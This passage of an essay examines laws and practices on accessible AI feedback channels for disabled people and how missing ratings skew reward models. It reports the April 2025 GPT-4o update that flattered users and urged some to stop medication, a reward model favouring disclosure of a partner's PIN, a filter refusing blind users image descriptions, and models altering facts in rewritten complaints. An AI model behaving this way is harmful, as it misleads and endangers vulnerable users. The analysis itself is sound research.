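The European Accessibility Act extends accessibility duties to private businesses, but only for listed products and services, including computers, phones, consumer banking, e-books and online shopping. General chatbots aren't on the list. A bank's chatbot almost certainly falls under the law as part of the banking service, and the pages where consumers buy a ChatGPT subscription probably fall under online shopping.

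Whether the law covers the chatbot itself is unclear. Its definition of e-commerce includes online services that consumers request "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". The more natural reading, it seems to me, leaves out someone who asks a chatbot when the pharmacy closes, because that person isn't trying to make a contract, though one could argue that everyone who opens an account makes one. The category for messaging and calls doesn't help, because it concerns communication between people. Until a court or regulator settles the question, disabled users can't count on this law when a general chatbot's feedback form doesn't work.

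Even businesses that the law clearly covers don't have to open a feedback channel. If they have a help desk or other support service, it must provide information about accessibility in accessible ways.

Compliance has started slowly. AbilityNet's *EAA monitoring* reports that 45% of organisations in a 2025 survey said nothing had changed since the European Accessibility Act took effect. Some may already have been compliant, but in separate research that April, only 11% of organisations felt confident they would be ready.

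### Do the required mechanisms exist?

The Web Accessibility Directive makes a feedback mechanism compulsory, and official monitoring gives some idea of compliance. In Luxembourg, SIP's *2025* (2026), a review by the government body that monitors websites, found that only half of the listed sites and 10% of mobile apps had an accessibility statement updated within the previous three years. In Austria, FFG's *Evaluation accessibility statements* reports that 55% of the sites and apps monitored in 2022 had a statement, 51% in 2023 and 57% in 2024.

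In both countries, a large share of public bodies hadn't met a basic and cheap requirement years after it took effect. A site without a statement may still have a contact form, so these figures don't show that half of the sites had no way to send feedback. An up-to-date statement also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the messages. The best evidence on how much people use the mechanisms is still from 2021, when most EU countries reported little or almost no feedback.

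Some people may not be able to use the forms at all. From 2022 to 2024, Austrian sites and apps failed nine WCAG criteria most often, according to FFG. These include keyboard access, keyboard order, control names and status messages, which screen reader users depend on to send a report. The figures cover whole sites rather than feedback forms, but there is no obvious reason to expect the forms to be more accessible.

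The National Disability Authority's *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025* gives an average accessibility score of 55.25% for websites that had a simplified review, up from 46.1% in 2024. Unless the authority reviewed the same sites both times, some of the rise may come from the choice of sites.

### The United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people. A 2024 rule under the ADA requires their websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The rule also covers websites and apps they offer through contractors, so it applies to a city's chatbot even if a private company supplies it.

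The first compliance deadline was 24 April 2026, but four days earlier the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended every deadline by a year. Governments serving at least 50,000 people now have until 26 April 2027. Smaller governments, and special districts such as water authorities, have until 26 April 2028. In the meantime, the ADA's general ban on discrimination still applies to their websites.

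The new dates may not be final, because the department is considering substantive changes to the rule and hasn't ruled out another delay. But in November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) still treated the extended deadline as real and described the time left as tight.

The ADA web rule doesn't require a feedback channel, but an older ADA regulation requires public bodies with 50 or more employees to have a grievance procedure for disability discrimination. Once the web rule's deadline passes, online grievance forms, online benefits appeals and any thumbs-down button on a city's chatbot will have to work with a screen reader. The text on these pages can still be too hard for someone who reads at Level 1.

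Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers the technology that federal agencies buy and use. Its standards are based on WCAG 2.0, published in 2008, which has no criterion on status messages. An agency's website could therefore comply even if a blind claimant's screen reader never announced "Appeal sent". Section 508 also lets disabled people file complaints about inaccessible technology with the agency responsible.

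The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, adds a duty to offer appeals. When a federal agency relies on AI for decisions that seriously affect people, those people should have timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies can use their existing appeal processes and shouldn't burden people unnecessarily. Together with Section 508, this should produce accessible online appeals. However, "where appropriate" gives agencies wide discretion, and they can waive the requirements in some cases.

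The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, which make many of the decisions that matter most to disabled people. Privacy International describes a child welfare tool in the Pittsburgh area that used disability status to calculate risk. After it flagged two disabled parents, their baby daughter went into foster care. The ADA rule can require the county to make its website accessible, but it doesn't give parents a right to contest a risk score.

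California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require a telephone line, an easy-to-read version or any other accessible format for these reports. Other laws partly fill this gap. California already requires its agencies' websites to meet accessibility standards, and the ADA web rule will apply to the state from April 2027. Someone who can't use an online form at all would have to ask for another way to report, and would probably get one under the ADA's general rules on communication.

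### Canada's standard

The only document here written specifically for disabled people affected by AI is Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), also called CAN-ASC-6.2. A committee of experts wrote it for a federal body that requires at least 30% of such experts to be disabled people. These are the clauses that concern feedback and redress:

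| Clause | What an organisation must do to comply |
|---|---|
| 10.1.3 | Make its tools for monitoring AI and reporting issues accessible |
| 10.2.1 | Publish accessible, plain-language information on how to contest the AI, before deployment |
| 10.2.2 | Make feedback mechanisms accessible and meet a plain-language standard |
| 11.1.5 | Use monitoring data, including reported harms, to improve the system |
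| 11.4.3 | Offer a decision without AI or with human checking, and explain in accessible formats how to correct, contest, change or reverse a decision |
| 12.8.2 | Keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, barriers and unfair treatment |
| 12.12 | Acknowledge and answer feedback, give a timeline, report progress, and let people appeal against the proposed remedy |
| 12.13.3 | Stop using a system that no longer meets accessibility or equity criteria until someone fixes it |
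| 12.13.4 | Update systems that harm disabled people, and design machine-learning systems to learn from recorded failures |

Clause 10.2.2 covers both the blind lawyer, through a technical standard, and the man at Level 1, through plain language. None of the binding laws above covers both people for feedback on AI. Clauses 11.1.5 and 12.13.4 also require organisations to use what people report.

Some parts of the standard would be hard to carry out. Clause 12.12 requires a way to contest decisions anonymously, but an organisation can't restore somebody's benefits without knowing who they are. It could let a representative raise the problem first, or give the person a case number to follow its progress. Anonymity also complicates the public registry. Organisations may include a person's feedback only with consent and if they can anonymise it, and the standard warns that disability data is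 highly identifiable. The registry would therefore probably omit some of the most unusual cases.

The duties in clause 12.12 also apply to feedback about accessibility and equity. They would cover a blind user's report of an unnamed button, but might not cover the same user's report of a wrong pharmacy closing time. Some limit makes sense, because acknowledging and answering every thumbs-down individually would be an enormous task for a company.

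The standard is voluntary. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it but can recommend that the responsible minister make it binding on federally regulated organisations. The Accessible Canada Act already requires those organisations, which include banks and airlines, to accept feedback about accessibility barriers, but it has no comparable clauses on AI.

### The UN convention and a UK accessibility act

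The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments that have ratified it to improve accessibility, including in private services. *Accessibility and the Limits of the Equality Act 2010* (Lawson, 2025) describes a case in which the convention's oversight committee found Hungary in breach for not doing enough to make a private bank's services accessible to blind customers. The same reasoning could apply to a government that did nothing about inaccessible chatbots.

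The committee distinguishes between new products, which must be accessible from the start, and existing ones, which governments can make accessible gradually, by fixed deadlines. A feedback form that a company launches today would count as new. But the convention binds governments, so a blind user can't rely on it directly against OpenAI.

The UK ratified the convention in 2009 and relies mainly on its Equality Act to meet these duties. Service providers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and someone who can't use a service can sue. Lawson, a law professor, calls this approach "patchy, splintered and heavily dependent on expensive and high-risk litigation by individuals". She argues for a separate accessibility act that would draw on the Canadian and EU laws and make regulation more coherent.

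Her argument is particularly strong for feedback controls. Few people would risk thousands of pounds in legal costs over an inaccessible thumbs-down button, even if it shut out many users, but a regulator could deal with it in one investigation. However, a UK act that copied the EU's list of products and services would leave it just as unclear whether general chatbots are covered. Drafters would need to name AI services and state that the duties cover reporting and appeals.

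### How detailed should the duties be?

The Department of Justice gave several arguments against strict requirements when it delayed the ADA rule, including cost. It estimates that governments will spend $16.9 billion in the first year of compliance and about $2 billion a year after that. It also estimates that a year's delay will save $2.8 billion over ten years.

By the department's own table, about $1 billion of that saving comes from paying the first-year bill later. The other $1.7 billion comes from counting one less year of upkeep in the ten-year period, which also means one less year of accessible websites. The department couldn't put a figure on what disabled people lose in that year. Dhenin (2026), in *The Justice Department Just Shut Disabled People Out of Essential Online Services*, reports advocates' view that the delay makes it harder to do everything from claiming unemployment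 benefits to voting.

The cost estimates also cover everything governments put online, including school and university course materials, so they are a poor guide to the cost of an accessible feedback form, which is a tiny part of a website and uses well-known techniques.

Box-ticking is a more serious worry. An education association told the department that tight deadlines could push schools into "rapid, procedural box-checking" instead of lasting improvements. The European experience gives this some support, since a public body can publish a statement with a feedback link and never check whether the form works. Google's detailed conformance report on Gemini also doesn't clearly cover rating an answer. But vague duties don't prevent box-ticking either, because a company can call its form "user-friendly" with even less effort, and a regulator then has to argue about what the words mean. The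 European Commission did get Meta to promise a two-click reporting tool under such wording, but more than three years after the law first applied to the company.

The last objection is that interfaces change too fast for detailed rules. The Canadian committee avoided technical precision because disabled people's needs vary and AI keeps changing. As a result, clause 12.12 only calls for a response "in a timely manner", and an auditor would struggle to fail an organisation that took six months. The Department of Justice objects that the ADA rule links to explanatory web pages that can change without notice. This could confuse a small town's staff, but the rule itself adopts a fixed text from 2018.

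I think the objection that interfaces keep changing is weaker for feedback controls than for AI in general. A chatbot may replace its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a menu or a voice command, but a blind person will still need to know what the control is called and whether the report went through. A group of accessibility organisations told the US government that even very complex learning technology can be accessible, especially if designers plan for it from the start.

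A law could therefore specify the results and let companies choose the design. It could require a company to show, after each major redesign, that people who use screen readers, speech input or plain-language help can find the control, send an understandable report and learn what happened to it. This would cost more than an automated scan, so lawmakers might exempt very small developers, as the European Accessibility Act does for the smallest service providers.

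## Does missing feedback change how models are trained and monitored?

A law can require a company to provide an accessible thumbs-down button, but the button achieves little unless the company uses the ratings. Ratings have changed a widely used model at least once, in April 2025, with bad results. No study appears to have measured how a model would differ if more disabled people or weak readers had rated its answers, so any estimate of the effect relies on arithmetic and research on other groups.

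### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* adds that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

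OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the role of user ratings in the model's flattery. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. But it had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from ratings.

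Ratings also helped the update pass its final review. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the product. The results for this update looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

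Someone who can't use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons is therefore left out of both the training signal and part of the release test. Even if everyone could rate, the test could miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose 1% of testers use a screen reader, and an update cuts their satisfaction rate from 80% to 40%. If everyone else stays at 80%, the overall rate falls only to 79.6%, a drop that a slight improvement for the others would hide. If the screen reader users can't rate at all, the measured rate stays at 80%.

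OpenAI promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. This could help small groups of users, because one tester's objection can count for more than thousands of ratings, but somebody still has to test with a screen reader to find the problems its users face. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for users who want to give feedback, which will probably attract people who already give it. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. If OpenAI judges long-term satisfaction by who keeps using ChatGPT, the measure will leave out people who gave up because they couldn't operate ChatGPT.

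All this happened more than a year and a half ago, and OpenAI may use ratings differently now. Anthropic says it may train models on the conversations people send with their ratings, and Google says trained staff review feedback. In these statements, neither company says how much a single thumbs-down counts.

### How uneven ratings shift a reward model

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for train times and each see two answers, one a wide table and the other a few sentences. Of the 8,000 sighted users, 60% prefer the table. Of the 2,000 screen reader users, only 10% do, because they have to move through it cell by cell. Sighted users rate the answers 10% of the time and screen reader users 2% of the time.

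| | Sighted users | Screen reader users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| People who prefer X | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Ratings sent | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Ratings for X | 480 | 4 | 484 |
| Ratings for Y | 320 | 36 | 356 |

The users as a whole are evenly split, but X wins 484 of the 840 ratings, or 57.6%.

A reward model usually turns such results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier for the chance that a person prefers one answer to another. Training looks for the probability that best fits the ratings, which for a single pair is just the share that X won. Turned round, the formula then gives the gap between the two scores:

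score of X − score of Y = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An even split of ratings would give a gap of ln(1), or zero. The actual ratings give ln(484 ÷ 356), so the table gains about 0.31 points when it should gain none.

Further training can magnify that gap. In a common method, the developer rewards the language model for high scores but penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. The best possible trade-off is

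new odds of X over Y = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ strength of penalty)

If the model originally wrote tables and sentences equally often, a penalty strength of 1 makes it write a table 57.6% of the time, and a strength of 0.1 makes it write one 96% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result exactly, but a modest preference in the ratings can still produce a strong one in the model's output.

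For two groups, the error in the ratings is

error = (group's share of users − its share of ratings) × (others' preference for X − group's preference for X)

Screen reader users are 20% of users but send 4.8% of the ratings, a gap of 15.2 percentage points. Their preference for tables differs from other users' by 50 points, so the error in the measured overall preference is 15.2% × 50, or 7.6 points. If both groups liked tables equally, the missing ratings would cause no error, no matter how few screen reader users sent ratings.

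The error is also small when the group is small, because other users far outnumber it. If screen reader users were 1% of the total instead of 20%, X would win 59.5% of a complete count and 59.9% of the ratings actually sent. Getting more people in very small groups, such as those who read with a braille display, to use the thumbs buttons would do little to change an average score.

A complete count wouldn't fully solve the problem for larger groups either. If sentences and the table score equally, training doesn't favor sentences, even though 90% of screen reader users want them. These users would be better served if the chatbot adapted its answers to the person asking, for instance when someone mentions using a screen reader. To learn this from ratings, the reward model needs the same information about the person as input, and enough ratings from people it applies to.

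The company could instead give more weight to ratings from groups that seldom send them. Counting each sighted user's rating as 10 people and each screen reader user's rating as 50 would restore the even split. But the company would have to know each group's reporting rate, and the result would depend heavily on just 40 screen reader users. If eight of them happened to choose X, rather than four, X would get 52%. That is still closer to the true 50% than the uncorrected 57.6%, so the correction is worth making where the rates are known.

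### Learning from hearts and thumbs

The train example assumes that people compare two answers. In practice, people usually rate one answer at a time and most answers get no rating, so a developer has to decide how to interpret a missing rating.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on "Love Reactions", hearts that users can add to an answer. Hearts are rare, but their meaning is clear and they are correlated with users staying with the product. They could put disabled users at a disadvantage if a developer assumes that users didn't love the answers they left without a heart. Suppose sighted and screen reader users both love 20% of their answers, but sighted users add a heart to half of the answers they love and screen reader users to only a tenth. The developer would then count 10% of answers to sighted users as successful, but only 2% of answers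 to screen reader users. A model trained on this data could learn to avoid the style that suits screen reader users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also lists signals that don't require a button, such as whether someone continues the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they return the next day. These signals would include people who can't find the heart button, but are harder to interpret. A blind person may ask a second question because the first answer was useful, or because the app misread the medicine label and they are trying again.

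*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, gives reasons to distrust thumbs ratings from any user. Its developers trained a model to predict when users would press thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions largely agreed with the main reward model about which chatbot versions were better, but they worked badly as a direct training target. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often skipped the thumbs and waited for the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up during the thanks and goodbyes at the end of a conversation, which encouraged flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictions only as extra scores for ranking possible answers.

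The bias against clarifying questions could especially harm people who have trouble writing. If a phone transcribes someone's dictated "can't take this medicine" as "can take this medicine", the best reply may well be to ask what they meant.

### Paid raters, written principles and AI judges

All this supports the objection that missing thumbs ratings matter little because companies have better sources. OpenAI described its thumbs signal as an addition to a stronger one. Reward models usually learn from paid raters who compare answers. Developers also write principles for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and use AI systems to judge answers. If these sources dominate, the blind lawyer's missing thumbs-down has little effect on training.

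That is probably true of most training today, but it helps disabled people only if they are among the paid raters, or if the principles and AI judges reflect their needs. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders know little about who rates answers for most reward models.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a large public collection of ratings that does describe its raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the paid research website Prolific. Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

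The best model depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven among those from Africa. To test what happens when one group chooses for everybody, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups from the US sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how other people had rated that model. Groups of 100 men picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people picked models that did slightly better on average across the population but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who checked only the average would have judged the all-white panel an improvement.

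PRISM can't readily show whether the same happens to disabled people. Kirk and colleagues list questions about age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, work and English proficiency, among others, but none about disability. The task took 70 minutes on average and involved a lot of reading, which would put off most people who read with difficulty. The slider could also be a barrier. The researchers hid its number so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones, but a blind rater needs to hear a value to know where the slider is. Paid rating can therefore exclude the same people as a thumbs-down button, and the company may not notice because it receives all the ratings it paid for.

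### Reward models and dialect

No one appears to have tested reward models on the writing of people with dyslexia or of deaf people whose first language is a sign language. The closest research is on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Speaking it is unrelated to reading skill or disability, but these studies test whether the form of someone's English changes a reward model's scores.

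Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software rules to rewrite them all in African American Language. They then tested how often 17 reward models ranked the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly ranked a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but ranked the answer that gave the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

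Awkward text may explain some of this. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of one rewriting tool only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. In a separate test, Mire and colleagues found that all 17 models scored mainstream English higher than African American Language when software had written the African American Language version, but only six did when people had written the pairs.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no consistent penalty for African American Language in ten reward models. Yang gave the models reasoning problems in standard English and African American Language, with the same correct answer for both versions. The differences in score were small and changed direction with the task. On average, scores were higher in standard English for problems about algorithms and higher in African American Language for logic and planning. Yang didn't test the models on choosing between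 better and worse answers, so the results don't contradict the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured, but they do make it hard to claim that reward models generally give African American Language lower scores.

Yang also found that nine language models trained only to predict text typically gave the correct next piece of text about 43% less probability in African American Language than in standard English. Because this gap exists before anyone rates an answer, more ratings from speakers of African American Language might reduce it without closing it.

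Models' accuracy on reasoning questions was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American Language than in standard English, but it fell by no more than 1.2 points when Yang added random typing errors to the standard version. This is mildly encouraging for people who spell badly, but the mistakes of someone with dyslexia aren't random, and a weak writer may also leave out information or put it in a confusing order.

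### What a written principle can do

Written principles could serve small groups better than ratings do. A developer could write "If the user mentions a screen reader, give timetables in sentences" and train the chatbot to follow it without ratings from blind users. Sighted users' preferences couldn't override the rule, because the training wouldn't depend on user ratings.

However, someone has to know that the rule is needed. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write instructions for an ideal AI system, and the main themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Accessibility was not a main theme, which is unsurprising because most people don't depend on it.

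An AI judge can apply a written rule to millions of answers, but it may misjudge matters that no written rule covers. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI filters for abusive language misjudged prejudice against disabled people when checked against disabled people's own judgements. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT ranked better-qualified job applicants lower when their CVs mentioned disability. Current models may do better, but a developer would need disabled people's judgements to find out.

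### Noticing faults after release

Complaints about a model in use can reveal faults that training and testing missed. The GPT-4o flattery was unusually easy to complain about, because it affected all kinds of users and made for funny screenshots. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* suggests that likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem. OpenAI was also monitoring usage and feedback that weekend, so the posts may not have been decisive. A fault that affects only screen reader users is unlikely to go viral. Complaints about the ChatGPT menu that switched on the microphone, for instance, appeared in a forum thread among screen reader users.

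As a remedy, the paper proposes that an organisation collect reports about one AI system and act on patterns in them. This approach doesn't depend on popularity. The United States monitors vaccine side effects this way, and officials investigate if reports of one side effect become unusually frequent.

The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the feedback system. Developers can fix faults quickly, but they can also ignore or hide what they learn. An outside body can apply public pressure but can't change the model, and it may run out of money. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. People who didn't speak English were the most seriously affected. Outsiders can therefore find a badly served group when their reporting tool reaches it, but YouTube never disclosed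 whether it changed anything as a result.

The proposal notes that some groups report less than others, and that people may not know about a reporting system or may find it too burdensome to use. It treats these as research questions and doesn't require the reporting tool to be accessible. This is a significant gap because counting reports can't reveal a pattern among people who can't send them.

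Counting reports is also less important for some faults than the proposal implies. A thumbs-down button with no label that a screen reader can read is broken for practically every screen reader user. A developer can confirm the fault in a minute from one clear report, so waiting for more reports would be a mistake. Counting matters more for errors that look like isolated mistakes, such as a misread medicine dose, because one report can't show whether the app makes the same error often.

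### FLARE-AI, one form for many companies

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI faults and built a new one. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. People who read at Level 1 are probably even less likely to find them.

The reporting systems in the survey required between four and about 20 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI requires six fields and can send one report to several companies and public databases. Reporting the same fault to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through the forms in the survey would require at least 17 fields, so FLARE-AI would be much less work for a person who types with a switch. This comparison is approximate because the shortest forms are for security weaknesses and wouldn't accept every complaint.

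Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and their advice improved the form. The form puts plain language first and technical terms in brackets, offers "unknown" as an answer to questions that need specialist knowledge, and makes contact details optional. These choices should help people who read with difficulty.

The form shows definitions when the user hovers over a term with a mouse, and uses highlighting to suggest which optional fields are worth completing. Someone using a keyboard or screen reader will miss this information unless the code provides it another way. The form also shows or hides questions based on earlier answers, so a screen reader user needs to hear when a new one appears.

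These problems are fixable, but the people consulted weren't especially likely to notice them. They came from AI companies, universities, security bodies, incident databases and policy organisations, and the list includes no disability organisation. The people who tried the form by reporting real faults were security researchers. Longpre and colleagues don't describe any tests with screen readers. Child safety groups took part, and partly because of their advice, the form has careful instructions for handling abuse material. Disability groups might have had a similar influence.

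They might have asked for a question about which assistive technology the person was using. The AI companies told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version and how the person accessed it. For an accessibility fault, they also need to know the assistive technology, but none of the categories of information in the survey specifically covers it. A blind user reporting a broken button could mention the NVDA screen reader in the steps for reproducing the fault, but if she doesn't, a developer may try the button with a mouse, find that it works and close the report.

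### What happens to a report inside a company

Moharana and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI products at a large technology company, including data scientists, safety analysts, designers and product managers. The researchers don't name the company, but they worked there, and five of the six list Google as their affiliation.

Some feedback never reached these staff. A data scientist thought that people with speech disabilities probably couldn't use one of the company's voice products and would "definitely not be able to surface feedback" about it. Another data scientist found some unintelligible recordings in a speech dataset. A colleague said they most likely came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such data, so the data scientist left the recordings out.

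Leaving out data like this can make a product look better than it is. Suppose a voice assistant fails on 38 of 950 clear recordings and on all 50 unintelligible ones. Its true failure rate is 8.8%, but leaving out the unintelligible recordings would put it at 4%. The company already has those recordings, and they are evidence of the problem from the people the assistant fails most often.

Even when a report arrives, it may not be clear which team should handle it. One company had detailed accessibility guidelines, written mainly for ordinary websites and apps, and separate, broader guidelines on responsible AI. Missing captions clearly came under the accessibility guidelines. A model that drew disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs seemed to come under the responsible AI guidelines, but one safety analyst said the team's tests covered gender, race and religion and "never focused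 on disability". Another analyst said the reviews for some launches hadn't covered whether the product worked with a screen reader. That analyst raised accessibility problems only if they looked "extra bad".

The two sets of guidelines can also conflict. One team wanted to let blind people ask questions about images, but a safety filter would block descriptions of sexual content that sighted users could see. A blind person who complained about a refusal would be reporting unequal treatment, but a safety reviewer might conclude that the filter was working as intended. The analyst who described the case thought the company should make an exception.

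Even when staff agree that something is wrong, they may not agree on who should fix it. One manager said that hardware and software teams passed an accessibility problem between them "like a hot potato". Generative AI complicates this, because one team may build the underlying model and another the product that uses it. Staff also lost touch with the experts who could have helped. One team lost its accessibility contact in a reorganisation and layoffs, and a product manager said that a central team had replaced its office hours with templates and self-service tools.

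Checking a report with disabled users was also difficult. One manager said the company aimed for about 10% disabled participants in its research, so a study of 20 people would include two disabled people, whose disabilities could be of any kind. A researcher wanted to study staff who use assistive technology, but getting approval took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities. The company designed these reviews to protect personal data, but in this case the delay meant that nobody heard from those staff.

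Persistence sometimes worked. A manager who noticed that a new AI product had no accessibility requirements added some, found people to test it and kept reminding colleagues for six months, until the company provided more support. A group of disabled employees collected feedback from its members, organised it and took it to senior staff. Unlike most customers, such a group can explain a fault precisely and knows whom to ask.

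The interviews by Moharana and colleagues show where reports can stall, but not how often. The researchers studied one company, usually spoke to one person per team, and didn't follow individual complaints from arrival to repair. At least one participant volunteered because they wanted to say that the company needed to do better, so the sample may lean towards critics. But people who never think about accessibility are less likely to volunteer, and reports may be most likely to stall with them.

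The employee group is the most promising route in the study, but it depends on who works at the company. A technology company may well employ blind engineers who can report a broken button to the right team, but it is much less likely to employ people who read at Level 1 in jobs where they could explain what is wrong with the complaint form.

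## What brings more people into the channels?

Companies and public bodies could bring in more reports by helping people write, giving them a person to talk to, asking disabled people directly, or simplifying the form. Good evidence supports only the first of these, and it comes from complaints about American financial companies rather than about AI.

| Remedy | Step it mainly repairs | Best evidence |
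|---|---|---|
| An extra route, such as an app | Finding and operating the channel | A 33% rise in reports in one city |
| AI help with writing | Expressing the problem | Complaint records and experiments |
| Help from a person | Most steps after noticing the error | Individual cases |
| Asking disabled people directly | Noticing the error | A test of three AI models |
| Plain-language or spoken forms | Understanding the questions | No direct trial |

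Requests for city services in Boston rose 33% after the city introduced an app, according to research cited in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). Some of the increase may have come from residents who already phoned the city and found the app quicker, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that a channel is reaching new people.

### Writing a complaint with AI

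The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, and companies must respond. It has published many complaints in the writers' own words, with their outcomes and the writers' ZIP codes, so researchers can see where people use AI and whether it helps.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 of these complaints from January 2022 to September 2024. It estimated the share of AI-assisted text across large groups of complaints rather than classifying individual complaints. The estimate rose from about 1.5% before ChatGPT, which must be false positives, to 17.7% by August 2024.

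The share of complaints written with AI assistance was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates than the state's median and 17.4% elsewhere. This is encouraging, because new technology usually spreads first among educated people. But the difference is small and describes areas, not individuals, so the graduates who live in those areas may have written the AI-assisted complaints. The share was 10.9% outside highly urban areas and 18.2% within them.

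AI help also seems to make complaints more successful. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) estimates that AI help raises the chance of getting money or other relief from the company by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

A simple comparison couldn't establish AI's effect on relief, because people who use AI may differ from those who don't. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023), an earlier version of the work that was later revised with data up to March 2024, instead uses two facts about each area from before ChatGPT existed: how many households lacked internet access and how many people had limited English. People used AI less where internet access was poor and more where English was limited. If these facts affect relief only through AI use, after allowing for things like income,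 education and the type of complaint, then differences in relief that follow them show the effect of AI.

That assumption is debatable. Limited English probably weakens a complaint written without AI, which would hide some of AI's benefit. Internet access may help people find evidence, which would exaggerate the benefit. These errors would push the estimates in opposite directions, so it is reassuring that the estimates were similar whether the researchers used limited English or internet access.

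Experiments support the result. Shin and colleagues had GPT-4 edit 20 real complaints from before ChatGPT to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing their content. In the first experiment, 210 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to compensate the writer. Edited complaints averaged 3.52 and the originals 2.78. People who had worked in finance also favoured the edited versions. No real money was at stake, but the experiments suggest that people with a sound case can lose because of their wording alone.

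These records include only complaints that reached the CFPB, so the studies show that AI help makes complaints more successful, but not that it brings in people who would otherwise have given up. The studies also don't identify disabled people or people who read poorly. The earliest AI-assisted complaints came mainly from areas where many people had limited English, so second-language speakers are the group most likely to have benefited.

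### When AI changes the facts

Someone who needs AI to write a complaint may also be unable to check what it wrote. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite 3,000 CFPB complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and places, and instructed them to keep every fact. Two other AI models then checked a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites. One flagged 3.3% of them as containing a changed fact that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%.

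At those rates, between 33 and 117 of every 1,000 complaints would contain a significant mistake. Today's leading models would probably do better, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and it was imitating a type of writer rather than tidying up someone's text. Still, a weak reader is likely to miss a wrong date or amount in a fluent letter.

The 6.9-point gain already partly reflects such mistakes, because it comes from real complaints, including any errors AI put in them. But it measures only whether the company gave relief, so a complaint counts as a success even if the company paid because of a detail AI invented.

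A reporting form could reduce this risk by sending the person's original words, or a recording of them, along with the AI's version. It could also read out the names, dates, amounts and the remedy they want before the person presses Send.

The benefit of polished writing may also shrink if software makes the decisions. Priest gave the rewritten complaints to three AI systems, which chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Complaints whose style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer got slightly more generous remedies. However, in the 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the gaps in how often the systems awarded money never exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

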